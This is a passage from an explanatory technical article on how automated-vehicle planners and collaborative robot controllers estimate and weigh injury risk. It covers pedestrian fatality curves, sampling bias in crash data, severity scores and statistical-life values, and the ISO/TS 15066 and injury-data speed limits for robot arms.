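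In an example with invented values, *c*₀ is 6, *c*₁ is 0.3 per metre per second, and *c*_area is 0 for a frontal impact and 1 for a side impact. At a delta-v of 10 metres per second, the exponent is 3 for the frontal impact, so *H* is about 5%. For the side impact it is 2, so *H* is about 12%. Being hit from the side raises *H* as much as adding *c*_area/*c*₁, or about 3.3 metres per second, to the delta-v of a frontal impact.

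In the US records, a blow to the driver's side of a car looks worse than the same blow to the passenger's side, largely because every moving car has a driver, while the passenger seat is often empty. A planner using the raw coefficients would treat the passenger's side as the safer one to hit, even when someone was sitting there. The researchers therefore made the coefficients symmetrical for the two sides.

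Dividing crashes by impact area can also leave too few cases in each group. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a study of cars that receive warnings by radio, fitted similar curves to GIDAS data. One impact zone had too few crashes to produce a meaningful result, so the analysis merged it with another. The paper cites the precise fit of the merged data as confirmation that the two zones were alike. This is weak evidence, because so few added crashes would hardly affect the fit whether or not the zones were alike.

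A planner that distinguishes several grades of injury needs a curve for each, and curves fitted separately can contradict one another. *Momentum-Based Access and Speed Control for Improved Safety in Heterogeneous Road Networks* (2025) uses published delta-v curves for car occupants, from MAIS1+ to death. Everyone with an injury of grade 2 or higher also counts towards MAIS1+, so the MAIS1+ curve should never fall below the others. Above 85 km/h, that curve is inconsistent with the curves for worse injuries, and the study uses it only up to that speed.

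Other developers have since adopted the Munich model. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) used its equations to train a driving system on recordings of US traffic. Any error in the original fit can therefore spread to systems whose developers never examined the crash records.

### Why early pedestrian curves were too high

For decades, published curves greatly overstated how often cars kill the pedestrians they hit. Rosén and Sander cite earlier estimates of 40% to 90% for the risk of death at 50 km/h, while more recent work puts it at about 10%. Rosén, Stigson and Sander, in *Literature review of pedestrian fatality risk*, found that every paper written before 2000 directly analysed data strongly biased towards severe and fatal injuries.

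Crash data can easily overstate the risk of death, because investigators are more likely to hear about a death than a bruise. If cars hit 1,000 pedestrians at 50 km/h and 80 die, the risk of death is 8%. A researcher who obtains records of all 80 deaths but only one in ten of the 920 survivors will have 80 deaths and 92 survivors, which makes the risk appear to be 47%.

Reweighting corrects this by counting each recorded survivor ten times, which restores the 920. Rosén and Sander calculated their weights by comparing the GIDAS sample with national accident statistics.

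In a logistic curve, this kind of bias changes *a* but not *b*. Recording only one survivor in ten multiplies the estimated odds of death by ten at every speed, which adds about 2.3 to *a*. The biased curve would still correctly show that an extra 10 km/h multiplies the odds by 2.5. But a planner also has to compare harm with delay or with a fixed limit, which requires the actual probability.

Most of the difference between the lower figures and the older ones probably comes from the sampling, rather than from safer cars and better medicine. One of the studies that Rosén and Sander cite for the 10% figure, by Davis in 2001, used British crashes from 1966 to 1979, so even crashes that old give a risk of about 10% when the analysis is sound.

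On the reweighted curve, braking from 80 to 60 km/h cuts the risk of death from 57% to 18%. The older results implied that almost nobody survived an impact above 60 km/h, so the same braking would have seemed nearly pointless. Rosén and Sander, who worked for the car safety equipment maker Autoliv, point out that the reweighted curve favours systems that help a car to brake.

British data give similar results. *Relationship between Speed and Risk of Fatal Injury* applied the same logistic method to recent British crashes, the German data and crashes from Birmingham in the 1970s, so the results can be compared directly. TransportXtra's *Speed link to casualties probed* (2010) gives estimates by the British research company TRL for crashes between 2000 and 2009. The table lists these estimates beside the values from Rosén and Sander's formula.

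| Impact speed | Risk of death, Germany | Risk of death, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph (32 km/h) | 2% | 1% |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 7% | 7% |
| 40 mph (64 km/h) | 25% | 31% |

Many more pedestrians are severely injured than killed. The AAA Foundation, a US road safety charity, studied American crashes from 1994 to 1998 and reweighted them to correct for the same bias. It estimated that the risk of severe injury reaches 10% at 16 mph, 50% at 31 mph and 90% at 46 mph. The journal version, *Impact speed and a pedestrian's risk of severe injury or death* (2013), counts injuries of AIS grade 4 or higher and puts the 10% point at 17.1 mph. At about 50 km/h (31 mph), a planner might use a risk of 8% or 50%, depending largely on whether its designer counts deaths or severe injuries. The American study also included vans, light trucks and sport utility vehicles, which may explain part of the gap.

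Injury risk also depends on age. In the American study, a 70-year-old struck at 25 mph faced about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old struck at 35 mph. A model that doesn't include age, such as the Munich one, therefore tends to underestimate harm to older pedestrians and overestimate it for younger adults. Rosén and Sander's curve doesn't cover children under 15.

The risk of injury at a given speed is also easy to confuse with the share of injuries that happen at that speed. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (Pickering and Burnham, 2022) reports a British finding that about a third of severe injuries to pedestrians occurred below 30 km/h. Low-speed collisions can account for many severe injuries because there are so many of them, so this share is not the chance that a pedestrian hit below 30 km/h will be severely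 injured.

### What crash records miss

The US database behind the Munich model also contains a disproportionate number of severe crashes, in this case by design. The *Crash Report Sampling System Analytical User's Manual, 2016-2024* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, explains how staff draw about 50,000 police reports a year from more than 6 million. Crashes that killed or injured a pedestrian make up 2.3% of the total but 9% of the target sample. Crashes in which someone in a newer passenger vehicle died or suffered an incapacitating injury make up 0.3% of the total but 4% of the target sample.

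NHTSA supplies a weight for each crash to correct for this, and warns that treating the file as a simple random sample may cause severe bias. Geisslinger and colleagues do not say in their paper whether they used the weights. If they did not, their model probably overstates the chance of serious injury, for the same reason the early pedestrian curves did.

Weights can't fully correct for crashes that nobody reported. NHTSA notes that many crashes are never reported to the police, though most of these involve only minor property damage and no significant injury. Leaving them out barely changes the count of serious injuries, but it raises the estimated risk per collision. If 10 of 1,000 slow collisions cause serious injuries, and only 400 collisions are reported, including all 10 of these, the risk appears to be 2.5% instead of 1%.

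Researchers can estimate how many cases are missing and adjust for them. *Pedestrian fatality and impact speed squared* (2018) combined all fatal crashes in France in 2011 with one in twenty of the year's other road injuries, then weighted the data to account for mild injuries that the police had missed. Its model fitted the data better when it used the square of the impact speed, which corresponds to the energy of the collision, instead of the speed itself. A logistic curve in speed is therefore a modelling choice, and other shapes may fit better.

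The speeds are also estimates. In about 85% of GIDAS pedestrian cases, investigators calculate the impact speed from the car's braking distance *d* and its estimated deceleration *a*, using *v* = √(2*ad*). A car that braked over 14 metres at 7 metres per second squared was travelling at about 50 km/h. If the road was more slippery than the investigator thought and the true deceleration was 20% lower, the speed was 45 km/h.

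If investigators consistently estimate speeds too high or too low, the whole curve shifts along the speed axis. Random errors flatten the curve because they mix slower and faster crashes together. To measure this effect, Rosén and Sander added more random error to the recorded speeds, measured how *a* and *b* changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. They concluded that their curve is reliable up to 50 km/h but may be slightly too low above that. This result depends on how large they assumed the original errors were, an assumption they based mainly on experience and common sense.

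The injury grades are a more serious problem for the Munich model. NHTSA's staff code each crash from the police report alone. US police officers typically sort injuries into broad categories, such as "suspected serious" or "possible", without a medical examination. An officer may record a bleeding scalp as serious when it is only AIS grade 1, or miss a grade 4 internal injury in someone who is still talking. Geisslinger and colleagues call their output the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, but their paper does not explain how they obtained AIS grades from police reports. Until someone checks the model against medical records, its output may be closer to the chance that a police officer would judge an injury serious.

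## Weighing minor injuries against severe injuries and death

A planner may have to choose between a path with a higher chance of a broken wrist and one with a higher chance of a fatal head injury. To compare them, it needs a severity weight for each grade of injury. The AIS grades can't serve as these weights, because they rank injuries without measuring how much worse one grade is than another.

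Relabelling grades 1 to 6 as 1, 2, 5, 20, 60 and 100 would keep their order, and so the same information, but would change averages. With the old labels, a patient with a grade 1 injury and a patient with a grade 5 injury average 3, the same as two patients with grade 3 injuries. With the new labels, the first pair averages 30.5 and the second averages 5.

### The Injury Severity Score

Hospitals meet a similar problem in patients with several injuries. In 1974, Baker and colleagues proposed a single score for such patients, based on 2,128 people hurt in vehicles and taken to eight hospitals in Baltimore. Dehouche (2022), in *The injury severity score*, re-examined their method. Baker's group had noticed that people with injuries of grades 4 and 3 did not die at the same rate as people with grades 5 and 2, although both pairs add up to 7. They therefore squared the grades before adding them.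 If *A*, *B* and *C* are the highest grades in the three worst-injured regions of the body, the Injury Severity Score is

$$\mathrm{ISS} = A^2 + B^2 + C^2$$

A patient with a grade 4 chest injury, a grade 3 leg injury and a grade 2 facial injury scores 16 + 9 + 4 = 29. Doctors still use the score and typically count 16 or more as severe trauma, according to *Physical functionality two years after major trauma*.

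Squaring the grades sets distances between them that the grades alone don't define. Going from grade 1 to grade 2 adds 3 points, while going from grade 4 to grade 5 adds 9. Baker's group justified the squares as "the simplest nonlinear function". Dehouche objects that cubes are no more complicated, and they rank some patients differently. A patient with grades 4, 4 and 3 scores 41 with squares, which is worse than the 38 of a patient with grades 5, 3 and 2. With cubes, the scores are 155 and 160, so the order reverses.

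The sum of squared injury grades doesn't fit the Baltimore death rates very well. Patients with grades 4, 3 and 3 and patients with grades 5 and 3 both score 34, but 43% of the first group died and 59% of the second. Patients with grades 5, 3 and 3 score 43, and 86% of them died, while patients with grades 5, 4 and 2 score 45, and only 62% died. Summing cubes instead would still give the higher score to the group with fewer deaths per patient.

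The formula determines how much more weight a planner gives one injury grade than another. A grade 5 injury counts 1.7 times as much as a grade 3 injury in a plain sum, 2.8 times with squares and 4.6 times with cubes. *Same Abbreviated Injury Scale Values May Be Associated with Different Risks* describes a newer score that triples with each grade, so a grade 5 injury counts 9 times as much as a grade 3 injury. All four formulas keep the grades in the same order, so that order can't be used to choose between them. The grades also combine several aspects of severity, including threat to life, permanent impairment and length of treatment, so a formula that predicts deaths well may still be a poor measure of disability.

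### Fractions of a death

The US Department of Transportation needs severity weights to judge whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It starts from the value of a statistical life, which is the total amount people would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million. This is a price for reducing risk, not for a particular person's life.

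The Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, page updated March 2026) gives the current US value as $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. Each grade of injury counts as a fraction of that value. *Crash Cost Methodology* (2026), from FMCSA, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, still uses the fractions in the department's 2021 guidance. The last two columns are calculated from these fractions.

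| Person's worst injury (MAIS) | Fraction of a statistical life | Value per person | Number equal to one death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 333 |
| 2, moderate | 0.047 | $667,000 | 21 |
| 3, serious | 0.105 | $1.49 million | 9.5 |
| 4, severe | 0.266 | $3.78 million | 3.8 |
| 5, critical | 0.593 | $8.42 million | 1.7 |
| 6, maximal | 1 | $14.2 million | 1 |

A moderate injury counts almost 16 times as much as a minor one, but a serious injury counts only about twice as much as a moderate one. The figure of 333 minor injuries to one death is imprecise because 0.003 has only one significant digit. Any fraction from 0.0025 to 0.0035 would round to 0.003, so the unrounded figure could be anywhere from about 290 to 400. Whether many small harms to different people can outweigh one death at all is a separate moral question.

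Analysts apply one fraction to each injured person, based on the grade of their worst injury, according to the Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016). Each fraction is an average for everyone whose worst injury has that grade and already accounts for their lesser injuries, so analysts do not add up grades for one person. But an injury that heals in three months counts the same as one of equal grade that leaves a permanent limp.

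A planner that used only the fractions would also leave out medical bills, lost productivity and legal costs, which FMCSA adds separately.

### Years of healthy life

Ideally, the department would have used estimates of what people would pay to avoid each grade of injury. Such estimates exist only for an average injury that causes a lost workday, so it used a measure of health instead, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year in a condition rated 0.8 counts as 0.8. Researchers often get these ratings by asking people how much healthy life they would give up to avoid the condition.

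A person with 40 healthy years left loses 40 QALYs by dying. An injury that lowers the quality of all those years to 0.9 causes a loss of 4 QALYs, a tenth of the loss from death. A broken wrist that lowers quality to 0.8 for three months causes a loss of 0.05 QALYs, or 1/800 of the loss from death.

The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, counts health lost rather than health enjoyed. It is the number of years lost to early death plus the number of years lived with a condition multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). The lifelong injury above, with a disability weight of 0.1, would again count as a loss of 4. The two measures can still give different results because their weights come from different questions. For the Global Burden of Disease study, the best-known use of DALYs, researchers described two people and asked which was healthier.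 Someone may judge a wheelchair user less healthy without thinking the person's life is going worse.

Both measures depend on age. A healthy 80-year-old with 8 years left loses only 8 QALYs by dying, so a planner that minimized lost QALYs would give that death a fifth of the weight of the 40-year-old's. The Department of Transportation avoids this by taking the fraction of remaining life lost to an injury and multiplying it by a single value of a statistical life for all ages. A planner can use these fractions without knowing anyone's age.

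### Severity classes and cut-offs

Car makers already grade injury severity under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of a vehicle's electronics. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists the standard's classes: S0 for no injuries, S1 for light and moderate injuries, S2 for severe and life-threatening injuries that the person will probably survive, and S3 for life-threatening injuries where survival is uncertain.

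Some of the boundaries are probabilities. A crash reaches S2 when the chance of a MAIS3+ injury is at least 10%, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022). Two almost equally dangerous crashes, with chances of 9% and 11%, therefore fall on opposite sides of the boundary. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) sorted 47 real and simulated contacts from 6.1 million miles of driving by the driverless car company Waymo, and all of them fell into S0 or S1.

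Engineers combine the severity class with an exposure class, for how often the car is in a situation where a fault could do harm, and a controllability class, for how easily people could still avoid the harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) shows that the sum of the three class numbers gives the level of care the design needs. An S3 fault in exposure class 3 needs the same care as an S2 fault in exposure class 4 if both are equally hard to control. Adding the class numbers treats one step of severity as equal to one step of exposure, even though the classes are only ranks.

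That causes fewer problems here than it would in a planner, because engineers use the sum only to decide how carefully to guard against each hazard. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard does not explicitly require engineers to quantify the net risk from all hazards together. They therefore never have to decide how many S1 injuries equal one S3 injury, whereas a planner must do so whenever one path risks several light injuries and another risks one severe injury.

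An even simpler method is a single cut-off, which gives injuries below a chosen grade a weight of 0 and all others a weight of 1. With a cut-off at MAIS3+, one serious injury equals one death, and no number of moderate injuries equals a serious one. Under the US fractions, a death equals 9.5 serious injuries, and a serious injury equals about 2.2 moderate ones.

One practical reason to use a cut-off is that often only severe events get reported, which is why *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) counts only S2 and S3 collisions, pooled into one class. A cut-off also gives testers a clear limit. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* applies a car-rating scheme to service robots, in which a 5% chance of a serious injury is acceptable and a 20% chance is not.

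Waymo's simulated tests count all collisions as well as those likely to cause serious injury. To pass, the software must do at least as well as a model of an attentive human driver on both measures. Minor crashes therefore matter, which avoids the worst effect of a cut-off, without setting how many of them equal a serious one. This works as a pass mark, but it can't be used to choose between two paths when each is better on a different measure.

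### When the weights change the manoeuvre

The choice of weights can reverse a planner's decision. Suppose a car with traffic close behind it approaches a stalled van. If it brakes hard, the car behind may run into it, usually causing minor or moderate injuries. If it swerves into the next lane, a collision is less likely but would be more violent. The table gives invented figures for how many people would be hurt if cars made each manoeuvre a million times.

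| Worst injury | Brake | Swerve | US weight | Cut-off weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1,000 | 200 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 2, moderate | 300 | 40 | 0.047 | 0 |
| 3, serious | 10 | 20 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 4, severe | 0 | 5 | 0.266 | 1 |
| Death | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The car swerves under the US weights, because braking does harm equivalent to 3 + 14.1 + 1.05 = 18.15 deaths, compared with 7.91 for swerving. With the cut-off, the car brakes, because braking scores 10 and swerving scores 27.

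Most of the difference comes from the moderate injuries. If each counted as less than about 0.008 of a death, a sixth of the official figure, the US weights would favour braking too. A designer can run this check on any pair of manoeuvres to find which weight the decision depends on.

A cut-off can favour the option with more deaths. If one manoeuvre seriously injured 20 people and another killed 15, the cut-off would favour the second, because it counts serious injuries and deaths equally. The US weights would favour the first, because they put its harm at 2.1, compared with 15 for the second.

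The value of a statistical life does not affect either comparison. At $14.2 million, the harm from braking comes to about $258 per manoeuvre and the harm from swerving to about $112. Doubling the value would double both figures, so swerving would still be less harmful. The value matters only when the planner compares injuries with something else, such as delay.

### Putting a price on a small risk

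In the 1960s and 1970s, analysts valued a life at the person's expected earnings, which gave retired people almost no value. Economists now estimate how much people will pay for safety, or how much they must receive to give some up. In wage studies, they compare pay in otherwise similar jobs that differ in danger. If 10,000 workers each earn an extra $900 a year for a job that kills one more of them each year, together they receive $9 million for one additional expected death.

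Workers may misjudge the danger, however, and a dangerous job may pay more because it is also dirty or remote. Surveys avoid both problems by stating the risk and asking people what they would pay to reduce it. But the answers are hypothetical, and the amounts often don't rise in proportion to the reduction in risk. Someone who would pay $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of death should pay about $2,000 to remove a chance twice as large.

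The Department of Transportation relies on wage studies. On the advice of a panel of economists, it considered only recent studies based on a complete census of US workplace deaths. It found 15 and used nine, whose estimates averaged $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. The figure has since risen to $14.2 million because of changes in prices and incomes.

The choice of studies affected the result considerably. The department rejected two studies because it considered their estimates, $21.7 million and $36.2 million, implausibly high. Including them would have raised the average to about $12.7 million. The rejected estimates may well be wrong, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi acknowledged that those in the first study were very high. But rejecting studies for their results makes the average depend partly on the department's judgment of what is plausible. Viscusi later examined how choosing a "best"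 estimate can introduce bias, in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life* (2018).

Government agencies have also disagreed about the value of a life. Mother Jones (2011) reported that US agencies were using values from $5 million to $9.1 million. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (2026) withdrew guidance from 2024 that had valued children's lives at twice the adult rate. Its reasons included weak supporting evidence and the appearance of inflating benefits to justify rules.

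A deeper objection is that people with less money can pay less for safety, however much they want to live. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* gives separate values for high-, middle- and low-income countries. A car maker that used local values would programme its cars to take more risks with people in poor countries, unless it also valued delay less there. The US department uses one value nationwide, regardless of age or income, which is a decision about fairness rather than a finding from wage data.

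Wage studies also measure how much extra pay people want for accepting a risk to themselves, which doesn't settle what risks others may impose on them. A roofer agrees to dangerous work in return for extra pay, but a cyclist hasn't agreed to the risk when a car overtakes too closely, and the time saved goes to the car's passengers.

Defenders of these values reply that officials who refuse to set a weight still use one. Suppose a safety rule costs $300 million and would prevent 20 deaths and 100 serious injuries. Under the US fractions, that harm equals 30.5 deaths, so the rule costs about $9.8 million per equivalent death prevented. Officials who reject the rule as too expensive are valuing a death at less than that, whether or not they name a figure. Geisslinger and colleagues make a similar point about speed limits, which already accept some risk in exchange for faster traffic.

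Converting the injury weights in the cyclist example to dollars in the same way shows how low they are. The designer first assigned 1 point to each second of delay and 0.05 points to each one-in-a-million chance of serious injury, so a serious injury counted as much as 50,000 seconds of delay, or about 14 hours. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, that values a serious injury at about $280, while the official figure is $1.49 million. Even the higher weight, which made the car stay behind the cyclist, comes to only about $1,100.

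This reply shows that a planner with a cost function has an exchange rate and that its designer should work it out, but not that wage studies supply the right one. A single decision also puts only a bound on the value of a death, since officials who reject the $300 million rule might value a death at $9 million or at nothing.

### What the Munich scale assumes

Geisslinger and colleagues declined to rank death against lifelong disability. They argued that a planner can link higher speeds to greater harm without any ethical judgement. This is true for ranking crashes that differ only in speed, since a faster impact makes every grade of injury more likely. But their planner also multiplies harm by the probability of a collision, which requires a measure of how much worse one crash is than another.

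Their harm value is the probability of a MAIS3+ injury, so it reaches its maximum of 1 when a serious injury is certain. A crash that is sure to break someone's thigh bone, typically a grade 3 injury, therefore counts as much as one that is sure to kill. They declined to rank death against lifelong disability, but their measure counts the two equally, along with a fracture that may heal.

A planner that counts only whether an injury passes a cut-off can undervalue braking, because it counts a death the same as any other injury above the cut-off. In the American pedestrian study, slowing from 74 to 50 km/h before hitting a pedestrian cuts the risk of severe injury by less than half, from 90% to 50%. On Rosén and Sander's German curve, it cuts the risk of death by about four-fifths, from 44% to 8%. The two studies cover different countries and vehicles, so the comparison is rough. To account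 fully for the deaths that braking prevents, designers would need a separate curve for death, and they would have to decide how much weight to give a death relative to a serious injury, which the Munich researchers declined to do.

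## Limiting a robot's speed by the injury it could cause

Robot arms that work beside people mostly avoid the problem of severity weights, because their controllers use a hard limit instead of a cost. ISO/TS 15066 sets limits on force and pressure, but a controller can't directly set the force of a collision. Vorndamme, Melone and colleagues explain in *Safe Robot Reflexes* that the first phase of an impact is too fast for the controller to respond, so the force depends on how the arm and the body part move and deform. Some early controllers stopped the arm as soon as they detected contact, but according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), they reacted too slowly to reduce the first peak of force by much. The arm therefore has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone, so the force limit has to be converted into a speed limit.

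### From a force to a speed

ISO/TS 15066 models a collision as two masses with a spring between them. The masses are the robot's reflected mass, *m*_R, and the mass of the body part, *m*_H. The spring represents the person's tissue, and its stiffness, *k*, is the force needed per unit of compression. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) derive the speed limit from this model in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*.

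Suppose the arm approaches a person at speed *v*. When it makes contact, the tissue compresses, the arm slows down and the body part speeds up, until both move at the same velocity. At that moment the compression and the force are at their highest. Conservation of momentum, which also gives the delta-v of a car crash, puts the shared velocity at *m*_R*v*/(*m*_R + *m*_H). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the arm had alone. The difference is

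$$\Delta K = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\,m_H}{m_R+m_H}$$

The combined mass *μ* is always smaller than either of the two masses. In this model, all the missing energy is in the compressed tissue. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores energy *F*²/2*k*, so

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2 = \frac{F^2}{2k} \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

If *F* is the highest force allowed, *v* is the highest speed allowed.

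*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's table, which gives the chest a limit of 140 N for sustained contact, a stiffness of 25 N/mm and a mass of 40 kg. For an impact, the force limit doubles to 280 N. With a robot of 10 kg, *μ* is 10 × 40/50, or 8 kg. The stiffness is 25,000 N/m, so the speed limit is 280/√(8 × 25,000), or 0.63 m/s. At that speed the chest absorbs about 1.6 J, roughly the energy of a one-litre bottle of water that has fallen 16 cm.

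The speed limit is proportional to the force limit, so an error in the force limit produces the same percentage error in the speed limit. With the Fraunhofer limit for the breastbone, about 110 N, the same robot may move at only 0.25 metres per second. This calculation still uses the specification's unverified stiffness, but an error in stiffness matters less because the formula uses its square root. If the chest were half as stiff, the speed limit would be 0.35 metres per second.

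Zanella and colleagues report that ISO kept the contact limits unchanged in Annex M of the 2025 standard. If so, the new edition did not adopt the Fraunhofer values, and an engineer who follows it would still get a speed limit of 0.63 metres per second for contact with the chest.

The specification derives its formula by assuming that the arm and the body part do not bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary. Any rebound comes after the tissue has reached its greatest compression, so it can't change the peak force.

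The speed in the formula is the arm's speed relative to the person. Someone who walks chest-first into a stationary 10 kg arm at 1.4 metres per second therefore exceeds the limit, and limiting the arm's speed can't prevent that.

### When a body part can't move away

A light body part moves away easily when something hits it, which leaves less energy to compress the tissue. A hand against a wall can't move, so it acts as if it had infinite mass, and the combined mass *μ* equals the robot's whole reflected mass. The table applies the formula to a 10 kg robot. The last column uses the sustained-contact limits, which are half the impact limits except at the face, where the specification doesn't double the limit for impacts.

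| Body part | Impact force limit | Stiffness | Mass | Speed limit if free to move | Speed limit if trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Upper arm | 300 N | 30 N/mm | 3 kg | 1.14 m/s | 0.27 m/s |
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

Trapping lowers the speed limit most for the hand, by a factor of more than eight. ISO/TS 15066 accounts for only part of this reduction, because it lowers the permitted force for sustained contact but does not change the mass used for the body part. The resulting limit for a hand is 0.68 metres per second, about four times the model's limit when the hand can't move. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification may underestimate the risk in such cases.

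### Reflected mass

The speed limit also depends on the robot's reflected mass, which is the mass a person feels at the point of contact and can differ from the arm's actual mass. If a uniform 6 kg rod swings about one end, like an arm with a single joint, its reflected mass is 2 kg at the tip and 8 kg at the middle. The middle is harder to stop because a force applied there has less leverage about the joint, although the middle moves at only half the speed of the tip.

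For an arm with several joints, the reflected mass in a direction *u* is

$$m_u = \left(u^{\mathsf T} J\,M^{-1} J^{\mathsf T} u\right)^{-1}$$

The matrix *M* describes how hard the joints are to accelerate in the arm's current posture. The matrix *J* converts joint speeds into the speed of the point that might hit someone. For the rod, *J* is the distance *r* from the joint and *M* is the moment of inertia *I*, so the formula reduces to *I*/*r*².

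ISO/TS 15066 allows a simpler estimate of the reflected mass, which is the payload plus half the mass of the moving parts. For the rod, this gives 3 kg everywhere, which is too high at the tip and too low in the middle. If the middle hit someone's chest, the estimate would allow a speed of 1.06 metres per second, while the true reflected mass would allow only 0.69.

Zanella and colleagues calculated how much such simplifications lower the speed limit for a Franka Emika Panda, a light research and factory arm, averaging over many positions and 20 directions of motion. Using the standard's mass estimate lowered the limit to 90% of its value for a free hand and the true reflected mass. Assuming that the hand might be trapped lowered it to 26% of that value, and doing both lowered it to 14%.

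A robot that can't tell which body part it might hit has to obey the limit for the face. For the Panda, that is 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if the head might be trapped. The average limit for an abdomen that isn't trapped is about 1.7 metres per second, so tracking people with cameras can allow much higher speeds. The system in *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* (2025) uses deep learning to locate people in the workspace, then sets the arm's speed to the maximum allowed.

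Tracking people makes the speed limit depend on the vision software. If the software misclassifies a face as a chest and lets a 10 kg arm move at 0.63 metres per second, the contact model predicts a force of about 300 N on the face, where the limit is 65 N.

### Mapping speed straight to injury

In 2012, four years before ISO/TS 15066 came out, Haddadin and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center developed a robot speed limit that did not use force as a variable. They ran more than 260 drop tests on samples of pig abdominal wall, using impactors of several shapes, and doctors graded the resulting injuries. The researchers then related the impactor's mass, speed and shape directly to the injury.

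The direct method predicts injury from the arm's reflected mass, its speed and the shape of the tool, because these are available before a collision. The controller can calculate the mass and speed, and an engineer can enter the shape. Force appears only during contact and also depends on the tissue, so predicting injury from force requires a tissue model and a second set of data linking force to injury. Errors in either would affect the speed limit. However, the direct method's results apply only to the tissue and shapes tested. An engineer can't adapt them to the hand by entering a different stiffness, as the ISO formula allows.

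Haddadin and colleagues set their limit at bruising with the skin still closed. For a 12.5 mm sphere, this gave the rule

$$v_{\max} = 4.7 - 0.3431\,m$$

Here *m* is the reflected mass in kilograms and *v*_max is in metres per second. The controller keeps *v*_max between 0.1 and 4.5 metres per second. A 4 kg reflected mass may move at up to 4.7 − 1.37, or about 3.3 metres per second, and a 10 kg mass at up to about 1.3 metres per second.

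The samples came from the abdomen, so the closest comparison is the ISO pain limit for an impact to a free abdomen, which is 220 N.

| Reflected mass | ISO pain limit, abdomen | Bruising limit, 12.5 mm sphere |
|---|---|---|
| 4 kg | 1.15 m/s | 3.33 m/s |
| 10 kg | 0.78 m/s | 1.27 m/s |
| 14 kg | 0.68 m/s | 0.10 m/s |

At 4 kg the bruising rule allows almost three times the speed that the pain limit does, which is plausible because pain usually comes before injury. Above about 11.5 kg, the bruising rule becomes stricter. This is probably partly because the rule is a straight line that reaches zero speed at 13.7 kg, although even a very heavy object does no damage if it moves slowly enough. The small sphere may be another reason, since it concentrates the load and the ISO figures in the table use only the force limit, not the pressure limit.

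The rule also differs from the ISO model in how it treats energy. A 4 kg mass moving at its speed limit carries 22 joules, while a 10 kg mass moving at its own limit carries 8. If kinetic energy alone determined the injury, the two figures would be equal. Either a heavy, slow blow damages tissue more than a light, fast one of the same energy, or the rule is stricter than it needs to be for heavy arms.

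Bruising is also a difficult limit to test because, as a team that included Haddadin noted in later tests on pig feet and chicken legs, dead tissue doesn't show bruises clearly. It can show cuts and fractures much more reliably.

### The Safe Motion Unit

Haddadin and colleagues built their injury rules into a part of the controller called the Safe Motion Unit. It checks the arm's motion 1,000 times a second. For each point that might hit someone, it finds the direction the surface faces and calculates the reflected mass in that direction. It then looks up the highest speed allowed for that mass and shape. If the planned motion is faster, the unit scales the speed down.

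Suppose a task calls for a speed of 2 metres per second, the part that might strike someone is the 12.5 mm sphere, and the reflected mass is 10 kg. The limit is then 1.27 metres per second, so the unit multiplies the speed by about 0.63. If the arm bends into a posture with a reflected mass of 4 kg, the limit rises to 3.3 metres per second and the arm can move at 2 metres per second. A single fixed limit would have to keep it at 1.27 metres per second throughout.

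The researchers tried the unit on a real arm, but the arm was too light to reach speeds above the limits set by the injury curves, so they scaled the curves down to a fifth of their original values. For the sphere and a 4 kg reflected mass, that lowers the limit from 3.3 to 0.67 metres per second. The test showed that the controller could keep an arm under a changing limit, but not that the original limits prevent injury, because the arm never came near them.

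The method has since spread beyond single arms. *Injury Biomechanics and Safety*, from the Technical University of Munich, where Haddadin later worked, lists extensions to motion planning and to robots as complex as humanoids. Each new use needs injury data for the body parts and shapes involved. In *A robotics perspective on experimental injury biomechanics of human body upper extremities*, Hamad, Kurdas and colleagues (2021) collected published impact tests on the arm and hand in a digital database, sorted by test set-up and type of collision, so that others could compare new results with old ones.

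### Hands and edged tools

People's hands touch robots more often than any other part of the body does, and many robots hold screwdrivers, sheet metal or circuit boards. The ISO limits apply to blunt contact, and the standards advise engineers to avoid edges and corners, but that is often impossible. So in *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) measured what such objects do to tissue.

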